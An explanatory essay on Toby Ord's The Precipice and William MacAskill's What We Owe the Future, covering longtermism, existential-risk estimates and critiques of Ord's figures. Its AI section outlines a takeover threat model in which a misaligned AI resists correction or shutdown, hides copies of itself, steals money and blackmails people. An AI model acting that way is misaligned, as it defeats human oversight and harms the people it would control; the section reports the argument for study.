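# The Precipice and What We Owe the Future: two longtermist books for the general public and their reception

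## The two authors, their institute and the ideas they inherited

*The Precipice: Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity* (2020), by the Australian philosopher Toby Ord, and *What We Owe the Future* (2022), by the Scottish philosopher William MacAskill, are books for general readers about humanity's long-term prospects. Ord writes about disasters that could end human history or permanently cripple it, while MacAskill discusses what people alive now owe to future people and could do for them. Both authors hold a view called longtermism, which MacAskill defines as the view that changing the long-term future for the better is one of the key moral priorities of the present.

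The two men had collaborated since they were students at Oxford. In 2009 they and Bernadette Young, a doctor, started Giving What We Can, a society whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities they judge most effective. Ord went further, capping his own income at £20,000 a year (later £18,000, rising with inflation) and giving away the rest. The society became one of the founding organisations of effective altruism (EA), the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. MacAskill later co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and in 2015 he published his first popular book, *Doing Good Better*, on how to give well. Much of this early work concerned global poverty and health. Both men already held that a stranger's distance in space does not weaken her claim to help, and their later interest in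 the far future extended this principle to distance in time.

When *The Precipice* came out, Ord was a senior research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an Oxford research centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded in 2005 and still directed. FHI was part of the Faculty of Philosophy, studied large questions about humanity's future, and for years shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. MacAskill was an associate professor of philosophy at Oxford with ties to the Global Priorities Institute, a separate centre for academic research on how to do the most good. FHI's ideas therefore reached his book indirectly, partly through a doctoral thesis he had read in draft and an academic paper he had co-written.

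Bloomsbury published *The Precipice* in the United Kingdom on 5 March 2020, and Hachette published it in the United States on 24 March, as the coronavirus pandemic was closing bookshops. Basic Books published *What We Owe the Future* in the United States on 16 August 2022, and Oneworld published the British edition in September with the subtitle *A Million-Year View*. All four are trade publishers, and both authors wrote for people with no training in philosophy. FHI had reached general readers once before, with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on the dangers of machines that far exceed human intelligence.

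### Existential risk

Existential risk, the central concept of Ord's book, is older than FHI. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom was then in the philosophy department at Yale.

Bostrom arrived at the definition by sorting risks by how many people a disaster affects and how badly it affects them. A car theft harms one person, who can recover from it. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable, while genocide is terminal for the people it targets but not for humanity as a whole. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Because the damage must be permanent, the category excludes a world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style Reich that lasted ten years, since humanity could eventually recover from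 either. Bostrom added that this makes such events no less horrible.

Bostrom judges whether something is an existential risk by what people know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this could not have happened, but Bostrom still counts it as an existential risk of its day because the people deciding could not rule it out. A probability of this kind is a degree of belief, which the available evidence may or may not justify, and nobody can calculate it from a record of past human extinctions. The best-known estimate in *The Precipice*, a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century, is also a degree of belief.

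Bostrom (2013) tightened the definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Extinction now counted only if it was *premature*, and an outcome in which intelligent life survived counted only if that life permanently lost most of its potential for *desirable* development. Bostrom also replaced an earlier classification, based on whether humanity reached a "posthuman" condition, with one based on technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Humanity could go extinct before reaching maturity, survive but never reach it, reach it in a hopelessly flawed form, or reach it well and then ruin its prospects.

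This scheme depends heavily on value judgements. A comfortable, peaceful civilisation that stayed forever at roughly today's level of technology would count as permanent stagnation, and so as an existential catastrophe, although many people would be content to live in it. Ord defines an existential catastrophe more simply, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and an existential risk as a risk that threatens this potential. Such a catastrophe could be extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or a lasting bad order, such as a worldwide tyranny with no way out. A plague that killed most people alive would not qualify if the survivors rebuilt.

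Bostrom also reported in the 2013 paper that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for total existential risk this century were fairly typical among those who had studied the question. Ord's headline figure of one in six, about 17 per cent, was therefore in line with what his colleagues already thought. This agreement is weak corroboration, because such estimates involve subjective judgment and selection bias, as Beckstead observed in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). The selection bias arises because people who think the danger is large are more likely to spend years studying it.

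The other point came from Ord's earlier work with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. When a scientific analysis gives a disaster a very small probability, most of the risk may come from the chance that the analysis is wrong. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the analysis contains a mistake, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of the disaster in that case, then the possibility of error alone contributes a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the original figure.

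### Expected value and the size of the future

Bostrom's reason for treating extinction as different in kind from other disasters came from Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who had co-supervised Ord's doctorate. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the largest difference between peace and the first war, but he believed the difference between the two wars was far greater. Civilisation is a few thousand years old and the Earth should stay habitable for perhaps another billion, so if the last one per cent also died, nearly all of civilisation's possible history would be lost.

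Turning this thought into a priority requires the idea of expected value, which Greaves and MacAskill (2021) define in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* as the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. By the figure they use, insecticide-treated bednets save a life for about $4,000 on average, so a charity that spent $400,000 on them could expect to save 100 people. If it could instead fund a research project that had a 2 per cent chance of saving 10,000 people and would otherwise save nobody, the expected value of the research would be 0.02 × 10,000, or 200 lives. Someone who goes by expected value would fund the research, knowing that it will probably save nobody.

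Bostrom applied the same arithmetic to the whole future. If Earth can support a billion people for a billion years, and each lives about a century, there is room for some 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point then adds 100 million lives in expectation (10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶). He considered this conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including both raised his lower bound to 10⁵² lives. He stated the assumptions behind the calculation: that lives usually have positive value, that the values add up, and that it makes no difference when a life occurs or whether the person exists yet. Someone who rejects the last assumption can reject his conclusion without disputing the numbers.

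Bostrom (2003) argued in *Astronomical Waste* that a standard utilitarian, who wants the greatest total of well-being, should put safety ahead of speed in developing advanced technology. Such technology could support an enormous population of happy people across the accessible universe, so every year of delay in getting there loses lives worth living. But a small increase in the risk of never getting there matters far more. If, for example, the period available for flourishing is a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of it. One extra percentage point of risk that humanity never gets there means an expected loss of a hundredth of the total, as much as ten million years of delay.

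Bostrom drew from these considerations a rule he called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and acknowledged that there are other moral ends. Ord's practical programme is similar, but he also appeals to what living people owe to the generations that built their world, an argument that doesn't depend on calculation.

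### Trajectories and strong longtermism

Maxipok treats the future as either saved or lost. Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, completed at Rutgers University in 2013, allows for other outcomes and is the clearest precursor to MacAskill's book. MacAskill read every chapter of the thesis in draft, Ord commented on it, and Bostrom and Parfit gave advice. When Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed him that July for *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, Beckstead had just become a research fellow at FHI and sat on the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

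Beckstead argues that humanity may survive for millions, billions or even trillions of years and that, if so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great. He also argues that some actions available now can be expected to change the course of that future by an amount that is "not ridiculously small", and he counts making it one millionth better as enough. He concludes that, from a global perspective, the effect of present actions on the general path along which humanity's descendants develop matters most in expectation. He limits the claim to good and bad consequences, setting aside other moral considerations, and applies it to the world's priorities, which need not be those of each individual.

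Beckstead calls that path the world's development trajectory, and suggests picturing it as a set of graphs that plot wealth, technology, happiness and other measures over time. A good deed can have an immediate benefit, as when a doctor cures a child's blindness. It can also speed the world along the path it was already on, as Edison did by inventing the light bulb, which somebody else would otherwise have invented later. Or it can change the path itself, as the United States Constitution did. The Constitution came from the deliberations of a particular group of men, could easily have been a different document, and is now hard to alter. Beckstead calls this last kind of effect a trajectory change.

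Reducing existential risk is one way to raise the value of the whole future by some fraction. Beckstead thought it potentially the most attractive way, because it works even for people who know little about what the future will be like. But teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might have a similar effect. Beckstead counts averting an existential catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change. MacAskill separates the two and uses "trajectory change" only for lasting differences in how good the future is, not in whether there is one.

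Beckstead devoted two chapters to objections from population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. He also found that the simplest assumptions behind his argument lead to what he called fanaticism: any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finite one. He had no solution to this, and wrote that he did not have great confidence in his thesis. A case that rested on one-in-a-trillion chances would be of little use in either book, and Ord does not need one, partly because his estimates of existential risk are large.

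MacAskill made his most ambitious statement of the position between the two books, in his paper with the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves. They argue for strong longtermism, the view that influencing the long-term future is the most important moral priority. Greaves and MacAskill credit Bostrom and Beckstead with earlier versions of the argument and try to make it more rigorous. They take the far future to begin about a century from now, and make two claims about the most important decisions people face today. The first is that every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future. The second is that each such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

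Their method is to compare the most good that money can do for the near future and for the far future. For the near future they again use bednets, which save 0.025 lives per $100 on average. For the far future, they estimate that about 10¹⁴ people are still to come if humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species and never leaves the Earth, and 10³⁶ if it settles the Milky Way. Even a 0.01 per cent credence in the Milky Way scenario adds 10³² expected lives, so the largest scenarios dominate any average. The argument does not depend on them, however. On the Earth-only figure, and counting each life equally, $100 spent on preventing extinction matches the bednets if it lowers the probability of extinction by one part in four million billion. It is hard to know whether any particular $100 lowers the probability by even that much, or raises it instead.

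MacAskill and Ord coined the word "longtermism" around 2017. MacAskill defended only the weaker form to the general public, that the long-term future is *a* key priority, and critics later disputed that choice.

Ord builds on these ideas with a survey of natural and man-made risks, and he gives a probability for each, so readers have specific figures to dispute. MacAskill makes a broader case that the task is both to survive and to improve the quality of what survives. He gives much attention to moral change and to the danger of value lock-in, an event after which one set of values governs the world for an extremely long time.

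The University of Oxford closed FHI on 16 April 2024, four years after *The Precipice* appeared.

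## How The Precipice arrives at a one-in-six risk

Table 6.1 of *The Precipice* lists Ord's best guess at the chance that each hazard causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Aird (2020) entered all of these estimates in a public database, where readers can compare them with other people's. In the version of the table below, the last column describes roughly what each figure is based on, and "anthropogenic" means caused by people.

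| Hazard | Ord's estimate | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Astronomy |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | Sky surveys, with judgment about survival |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | Geology, with judgment about survival |
| *All natural risks* | *1 in 10,000* | Humanity's survival so far |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | Survival so far, adjusted by judgment |
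| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Chance of war times chance that it is existential |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Climate science, with judgment about extreme cases |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Judgment |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | Judgment |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Judgment |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | Judgment |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Judgment, informed by surveys of researchers |
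| *All anthropogenic risks* | *1 in 6* | Combination |
| *Total* | *1 in 6* | Combination |

The table gives Ord's personal estimates, which he deliberately kept separate from the scientists' figures he reports elsewhere in the book, such as the probability that an asteroid more than ten kilometres across will hit the Earth. In the interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord said it would have been almost irresponsible to write a whole book calling these risks serious without revealing whether he meant one in a million or something much higher. He did not think his chapters would compel a reader to accept his estimates.

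Ord dates a catastrophe from the point of no return, which may come long before anyone dies. For an approaching asteroid, that point is the last moment when people could launch a deflection mission or start stockpiling enough food. A climate disaster that kills people in 2300 belongs in the table if its point of no return falls before 2120.

### Natural risks

The argument about natural risks is the most rigorous part of the table, and it doesn't need a complete list of hazards. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural extinction risk were 1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving that long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. At a risk of 1 in 2,000 per century, the chance would be about 37 per cent, so survival to date would be unsurprising. Ord concludes that the true risk is probably below 1 in 2,000 per century.

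He worked out the mathematics in a 2019 paper with Andrew Snyder-Beattie and Michael Bonsall. According to Aird's summary, they found that the risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 per year and probably below 1 in 100,000. If the count starts with the genus *Homo* instead of our own species, the risk is probably below one in a million per year, or about 1 in 10,000 per century. Fossils of other species suggest a similar figure. If a typical species lasts a million years, it has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying out in any given century.

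This reasoning covers hazards that nobody has discovered yet, which is an advantage because scientists recognized some known hazards only recently. They confirmed in 1960 that asteroids cause impact craters, and proposed in 1980 that one had killed the dinosaurs.

Survivors will always find an unbroken record behind them, however dangerous their world is, so that record may not show that the risk is low. Ord's answer draws on a paper by Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark. If the risk were very high, most remaining civilisations would die out each century, so nearly all observers would find themselves on planets that formed early, or at an early point in their species' history. Humans seem to be in neither position. Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, objected that a much younger species might not yet be clever enough to ask the question. Ord granted that there were complications, and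 that some theories about reasoning from one's own existence would pose problems for parts of the book.

The record is also much weaker evidence about collapse than about extinction, since for most of those 2,000 centuries there was no civilisation to lose. It is informative only about hazards that have not grown worse. Ord thinks people have, if anything, become harder to wipe out, because they once lived on a single continent and now live on many, with more kinds of crops and better technology. No comparable record exists for nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, which removes one good reason for thinking those risks are low but doesn't show that they are high.

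For particular natural hazards, Ord starts with how often they occur and then asks whether humanity would survive them. Astronomers know of four asteroids more than ten kilometres across in near-Earth orbits and believe they have found them all. An asteroid that size hits the Earth in about one in 1.5 million centuries. The risk for the coming century is at least a hundred times smaller, because astronomers have plotted the orbits and none of the four is on course to hit. Comets that large are about as frequent, travel faster and give less warning, so they may account for much of Ord's one-in-a-million estimate.

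A supervolcanic eruption, which releases more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of molten rock, has about a 1 in 200 chance of occurring in a century. Ord expects humanity to survive most such eruptions. Early printings of the book said that the very largest, those the size of the Toba eruption about 74,000 years ago, occur once every 80,000 years. *The Precipice*'s *Errata* corrects this to once every 800,000 years. Ord says he derived his table entry from the correct figure, so the entry is unchanged.

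The supervolcano entry still looks high. One Toba-sized eruption in 800,000 years is 1 in 8,000 per century. If only eruptions of that size matter, a 1 in 10,000 risk means that four out of five would permanently wreck humanity's prospects, yet people with stone tools survived Toba. Ord rounds most entries to the nearest power of ten, which narrows the gap somewhat. An unrounded estimate of 1 in 30,000 would appear as 1 in 10,000, and would mean that only about a quarter of these eruptions would do such damage.

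### Nuclear war and climate change

Ord guesses that there is a 5 per cent chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next century and a 2 per cent chance that such a war would end human potential. Multiplying the two gives his nuclear risk figure of 0.1 per cent. He had expected a higher number before he did the research. The main known route to extinction is nuclear winter, in which smoke in the upper atmosphere cools the Earth and shortens growing seasons. Ord settled on a lower number mainly because the scientists now studying nuclear winter do not claim it would kill everyone, although Carl Sagan once thought it could. Ord also found it hard to see why industrial society would collapse in New Zealand, for example, which is an unlikely target and has a long coastline to fish from.

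Even Ord's 2 per cent is at least 200 times the estimate of one such scientist, Luke Oman, who co-authored a 2007 study of nuclear winter. Oman estimated a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 that a war putting 150 million tonnes of black carbon into the air would reduce the human population to zero. Ord's figure is higher partly because he also counts unrecoverable collapse and has to allow for future arsenals much bigger than today's.

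Climate change was one of the main subjects on which Ord changed his mind while writing. He had hoped to show that it could not be much of an existential risk, but this was harder than he expected. A paper in *Nature* had ruled out a runaway greenhouse effect, in which the oceans boil away, at any concentration of carbon dioxide. But he could not dismiss a "moist greenhouse", with perhaps 40°C of warming, as firmly. The Earth has been much hotter in the past, which is somewhat reassuring, though evidence about ancient climates is coarse, the continents were arranged differently, and the present rate of warming may be unprecedented.

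More ordinary warming was also very uncertain. Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in temperature from doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and when Ord wrote, the scientific consensus was that it had a two-thirds chance of lying between 1.5°C and 4.5°C. If emissions produce between one and two doublings, that range implies warming of anywhere from 1.5°C to 9°C. Burning all known fossil fuel reserves might cause 9 to 13°C of warming. Frozen soils and methane deposits under the sea hold more carbon than people have emitted so far. Scientists expect any release to be slow but can't put firm bounds on it.

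These climate models project temperatures, but they don't estimate the probability that humanity never recovers. Ord's 1 in 1,000 reflects his inability to rule out the worst cases. A critic can fairly say that failing to rule out an outcome is weak evidence for any particular probability, whether 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

Both hazards could also do harm indirectly, by making other disasters more likely. Ord guessed that without climate change, total existential risk over the century would be 0.1 to 1 percentage points lower, partly because international tensions would ease and committed people could work on other problems. He acknowledged that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk rate the danger much higher than he does, largely because of such indirect effects. He guessed that war between great powers accounts for about a tenth of all existential risk,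 or some 1.7 percentage points. Most of that must be included in other rows of the table, since the nuclear row is only 0.1 percentage points.

### Pandemics and unknown dangers

The Black Death, the epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas, and the 1918 influenza each killed roughly 5 to 10 per cent of the world's population. Humanity survived all of them, and Ord puts the risk from natural pandemics at only 1 in 10,000. But he does not classify them as a natural risk, because crowding and air travel have changed how diseases arise and spread, while medicine has improved the defence against them. He is unsure which effect is larger.

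Ord estimates that the risk from engineered pandemics is more than 300 times higher than the risk from natural ones, because the people behind them may intend to kill. Natural selection favours germs that spread, and killing the host often hinders that, whereas a weapons programme or a murderous cult would be trying to cause deaths. Ord attributes little of the risk to well-meaning laboratories that make pathogens more dangerous to study them, since the results stay fairly close to wild strains. Over the whole century, he thinks more of the risk comes from small groups that want to kill everyone than from states. Such groups are weak today, but students can learn to use techniques that required a leading scientist only a few years earlier. As more people become able to engineer a pandemic, the chance grows that one of them will be willing to do it.

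Ord also said that he had held back "quite a lot" about the worst possibilities, for fear of giving someone ideas. This is a sensible precaution, but outsiders therefore cannot fully check the table's second-largest estimate for a specific danger. Ord acknowledged this problem and said that people should not simply trust those who claim to have heard frightening things.

The remaining large entries are vaguer still. "Other" anthropogenic risks, at 1 in 50, include lasting dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. Unforeseen risks get 1 in 30. Including them is reasonable, because nobody in 1900 would have listed nuclear weapons or AI, but that history is no basis for choosing 1 in 30 over 1 in 300.

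### Combining the figures

If the risks are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is the product of the chances of escaping each. Taking AI first, then engineered pandemics, unforeseen risks, other anthropogenic risks and the three hazards at 1 in 1,000:

0.9 × 29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50 × 0.999³ ≈ 0.822

That leaves a total risk of 17.8 per cent, slightly more than one in six (16.7 per cent). The natural hazards are too small to affect the result. Adding the risks would give 19 per cent, but this counts futures headed for two disasters twice. If the dangers tend to occur together, the total is lower than if they were independent, although it cannot fall below the 10 per cent for AI alone.

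Ord gives even odds to smarter-than-human machines this century and a one-in-five chance that humanity then loses control of its future, which makes the risk from AI one in ten. Without AI, the total risk is 8.7 per cent. Removing nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage instead leaves it at 17.6 per cent. These three rows, which cover the most familiar hazards, together contribute about a quarter of a percentage point, and almost all of the total comes from four rows that rest on judgment. Even if Ord had exaggerated the climate risk a hundredfold, correcting it would leave the total at about one in six.

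Ord told readers not to treat the numbers as completely objective or precise. He meant them to show the right order of magnitude, and he wrote in the table's caption that each could easily be three times higher or lower. The total would be about 6 per cent if every entry were three times too high, and about 47 per cent if every entry were three times too low.

Ord's figures, including the one-in-six total, also allow for the efforts he expects people to make to reduce the risk. His estimate for "business as usual", in which humanity goes on mostly ignoring the dangers while its power grows, is about one in three. He compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun. He thought people would probably remove one bullet, and could remove almost all the danger with a serious effort. He expected near misses and visibly powerful technology to alarm governments into acting. Ord suggested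 that one in three might in some sense be the better headline, because it shows how much depends on the response, but he kept the lower figure because "business as usual" is hard to define.

### Precision and anchoring

Michael Aird, who then worked with the research group Convergence Analysis, admired the book but thought a factor of three was a surprisingly narrow margin for this subject. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), he pointed out that the uncertainty about the biggest risks is lopsided, since a 10 per cent estimate can easily be a hundred times too high but cannot be a hundred times too low. A commenter replied that the margin follows from rounding to powers of ten, because a number more than about 3.16 times too high or too low would round to a different power. That might be where the factor of three comes from, but it does not explain why Ord should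 be confident that he has the right power of ten.

Aird also found several rows surprisingly high relative to others. He could not see why other environmental damage, such as resource shortages and the loss of species, would be as dangerous as nuclear war and ten times as dangerous as natural pandemics, though he admitted that he had no real argument against it. The entries for unforeseen and other risks are 20 to 33 times those for nuclear war or climate change. Aird suggested that if these entries are right, people who work on existential risk may be giving too little attention to dystopias and to general work such as improving how institutions make decisions. He was also unsure how much the AI row covers. It clearly includes a machine seizing power, but it may not include deliberate misuse by people or a gradual surrender of control.

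Aird warned of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears, which Ord does not mention explicitly. No other single source offered estimates nearly as comprehensive, so readers had little to draw them away from Ord's. Aird wrote that merely learning Ord's views had moved his own quite significantly towards them. This may be reasonable deference to someone who had thought about the subject for longer. But if many people defer in the same way, their agreement in later surveys will add no evidence.

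The other estimates in Aird's database vary widely. The median answer at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk was a 19 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median of 1 per cent and a mean of 8 per cent in July 2019. Around the time *The Precipice* was published, MacAskill put existential risk in the 21st century at about 1 per cent, far below the one in six given in that book. These people were not all estimating the same thing, and Aird warned that many of them had probably seen one another's figures.

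### The dispute over engineered pandemics

The sharpest disagreement concerns engineered pandemics. James Fodor, in a critical review from 2020 that Aird's database includes, put the risk of extinction at about two in a million, some 17,000 times below Ord's 1 in 30. He complained that Ord never explains how he derived his numbers in a book of more than 400 pages, and he set out his own derivation as five conditions, each of which must hold:

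- A pathogen capable of causing extinction is biologically possible (1 per cent).
- Engineering it becomes feasible within a century (10 per cent).
- Someone produces and releases it (20 per cent).
- Public health measures fail in all major countries (10 per cent).
- Tests, treatments and vaccines come too late (10 per cent).

Multiplying gives 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.000002.

Fodor's strongest point is that even a terrible plague could fall far short of causing extinction. If about 7,000 people are enough to keep the species going, a disease and its consequences would have to kill more than 99.9999 per cent of humanity. The deadliest known infection that passes readily between people, a strain of Ebola, kills around 90 per cent of those who catch it. Engineers also face trade-offs, because changing one property of a germ tends to alter others. Ord cites a 2012 experiment that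 made a bird flu virus transmissible through the air between ferrets, and mentions the virus's estimated 60 per cent death rate in people. Fodor replied that none of the ferrets infected through the air had died.

He also doubted that anyone would have both the ability and the motive. A cult would struggle to test such a weapon in secret, and a state could not use it as a deterrent without revealing enough for others to prepare a defence. The spread of biotechnology that worries Ord also gives better tools to the far larger number of people trying to prevent disease.

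Aird notes that Will Bradshaw challenged some of Fodor's inputs in the comments on the review. There are also reasons to distrust their product. Fodor estimated only extinction, while Ord's figure includes unrecoverable collapse. The last two conditions are likely to occur together, since a pathogen that gets past quarantine in every country would leave little time for a vaccine. Fodor meant each percentage to assume that the earlier conditions had been met, but this is easy to forget when assigning a series of small numbers, and five modest underestimates multiply into a very large one. He asked readers not to take his figures very seriously.

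His scheme is still a useful test of Ord's estimate. To get 1 in 30 from the same five conditions, each would need a probability of about 50 per cent (0.5⁵ is roughly 3 per cent). That seems too high for the first condition, and perhaps for the third. Other published estimates also fall well below Ord's. A 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Snyder-Beattie, Ord's co-author on natural risk, works out at about 0.02 per cent per century for biological warfare and terrorism, though the 2008 conference had a median of 2 per cent. Judging by the published estimates, 1 in 30 looks more likely to be too high than too low. However, replacing Ord's pandemic figure with Fodor's only lowers the total risk from 17.8 to 15 per cent. Using Fodor's estimate for AI as well, 0.05 per cent, still leaves 5.6 per cent, nearly all of it from the unforeseen and "other" risks, which he did not examine.

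### Ord's later revisions

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave in California on 4 February 2024, Ord returned to four of the book's risks. He offered no new probabilities, saying that he had rounded the old ones heavily and none had moved very far. He judged that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the picture for pandemics and AI was mixed.

On climate, the world no longer seemed to be on the path of the worst standard emissions scenario. Scientists had also narrowed the likely range of climate sensitivity from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C, and thought it 95 per cent likely to be below 5°C. The earlier range had left about a one in six chance of a value above 4.5°C, where much of the existential risk from climate change lay. In Ord's view, cutting emissions had made the world safer, whereas the research on sensitivity showed that it had been somewhat safer all along. He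 may later have become less sure of this. In the online discussion of *The Precipice Revisited*, someone who appears to be Ord mentioned the long run of unprecedented heat and conceded that "mixed" might be a better summary for climate too.

Nuclear risk had risen, partly because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had brought nuclear powers closer to war. New START, the last major treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, was due to expire in February 2026 with little prospect of a replacement. The MacArthur Foundation, which had provided about 45 per cent of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had left the field. Ord now thought that stockpiles would probably grow after decades of decline. This weakened one reason for his low estimate, which was that there was no known way for a war with existing arsenals to cause extinction. But doubling his estimate of nuclear risk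 would add less than a tenth of a percentage point to the total.

Ord saw both bad and good signs on pandemics. Covid-19 had shown that countries unite against a common threat for only a few months, and that health agencies he had respected could perform badly. He was surprised at how little governments then spent on preparing for the next pandemic. He was also surprised at how little had changed in risky laboratory research, even though investigators were about evenly split on whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory. But several vaccines were ready within a year, compared with a previous record of ten years. He also had hopes for cleaner indoor air and for genetic sequencing that can detect an unknown pathogen in a patient or in waste water, since both would work against new diseases and neither helps an attacker. His new worry was that language models would give more people the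 knowledge to make a biological weapon, unless developers removed that ability.

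## The Precipice on artificial intelligence

*The Precipice* attributes about ten of its roughly 17 percentage points of total risk to "unaligned AI", meaning AI whose goals conflict with what people want. Most other writers call this misaligned AI. Ord is mainly concerned with what happens once artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do nearly all the intellectual work people do, surpasses humans. An 80,000 Hours interviewer later recalled that Ord wrote the book in 2018 and 2019, when the most impressive AI systems were playing games.

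### The argument

Ord began with a 2016 survey in which AI researchers gave, on average, a 50 per cent chance that by 2061 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. He also pointed to programs that had learned to play Atari video games from only the score and the pixels on the screen. He regarded them as a proof of concept for agents that can pursue goals in many different environments.

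One leading approach to AGI combined deep learning, which trains a large network of simulated neurons on data, with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions, and training strengthens those that earn the most reward according to a formula called the reward function. In a game, the reward can be the score. For a system acting in the wider world, the formula would have to capture what people care about, and Ord argued that nobody knows how to write that down or how to make a machine learn it reliably. A system trained on an imperfect substitute would pursue that instead of what people care about.

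People normally correct faulty software, but this may not work with a very capable agent. If the designers change its reward function or switch it off, it will get less of what it currently seeks, so it has a reason to stop them. It also has a reason to acquire computing power, money and human help, because these make almost any goal easier to achieve. Resisting correction and gathering resources are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues for the sake of something else, and they require neither malice nor a survival instinct. Ord wrote that researchers did not yet know how to make a system that, when its goals conflicted with human values, would adopt those values instead of trying to overcome the humans.

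Such a system could take control without an army of robots. It could hide copies of itself on insecure computers around the world, so that nobody could simply unplug it. It could steal money and then pay, persuade or blackmail people into doing physical tasks for it. Ord mentions Genghis Khan, Hitler and Stalin, who had human-level intelligence and started with the power of one individual, but gained a substantial share of the world's power.

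The result could be an existential catastrophe even if everybody lived, because humanity would have permanently given up control of its future. What came next would depend on how a few people had set up the machine. Ord allows that with luck the outcome might be decent, but it might equally be terrible and irreversible.

### Where the one in ten comes from

Ord took his one-in-two chance of AGI this century from what he called the overall view of the expert community, but the survey answers depended heavily on the wording. Researchers asked when machines could do all *tasks* gave even odds by 2061, which implies a chance well above one half by 2120, the end of Ord's century. Those asked when machines could take over all *occupations* gave even odds only by 2138, a date Ord reports in a footnote. One in two falls between the chances these answers imply and seems a reasonable reading of inconsistent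 survey results.

The other factor, a one-in-five chance that humanity then loses control, is Ord's own judgment. He wrote that everyone agrees the evidence and arguments about AI are far from watertight, and that his estimates draw on more than he could fit into a few pages. He could have compared his judgment with the survey, which also covered how badly things might go. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the survey with collaborators and has repeated it several times. According to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), that year's questions were nearly identical to those of 2016.

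For that round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because a minority of researchers gave very large numbers.

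Ord's figure is therefore twice the median. The real gap is somewhat wider, because the survey question had no time limit and covered any kind of AI disaster, including deliberate misuse. Someone who agreed with Ord about unaligned AI in the next hundred years should have answered at least 10 per cent. Ord relies on AI researchers for estimates of when AGI will arrive, but is more worried than most of them about what happens afterwards. This is defensible if they have spent their careers building AI and little time studying how to control it. But a critic can add that they have not spent their careers on forecasting either, which is a reason to doubt their estimates of when AGI will arrive.

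Ord thinks the disagreement matters less than it appears to. He argues that someone who puts the risk at 1 in 100 would need only modest evidence to reach 1 in 10, and that either figure would make AI a key global priority. These probabilities correspond to odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 9, so evidence eleven times more likely in a world headed for catastrophe than in one that isn't would be enough. Equally strong evidence in the other direction would lower Ord's own estimate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100.

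### Fodor's objections

James Fodor split the risk from AI into four conditions, much as he had split the risk from engineered pandemics into five. His estimate, 0.05 per cent, is 200 times lower than Ord's. One commenter on his 2020 review assigned probabilities to the same four conditions and got about 1 per cent.

| Condition | Ord | Fodor | Commenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| People build AGI within a century | 50% | 50% | 80% |
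| It gains the power to dominate humanity | 20% for this and the next two together | 10% | 5% |
| It has a reason to do so | | 10% | 30% |
| It causes extinction or keeps control permanently | | 10% | 99% |
| **Result** | **10%** | **0.05%** | **about 1%** |

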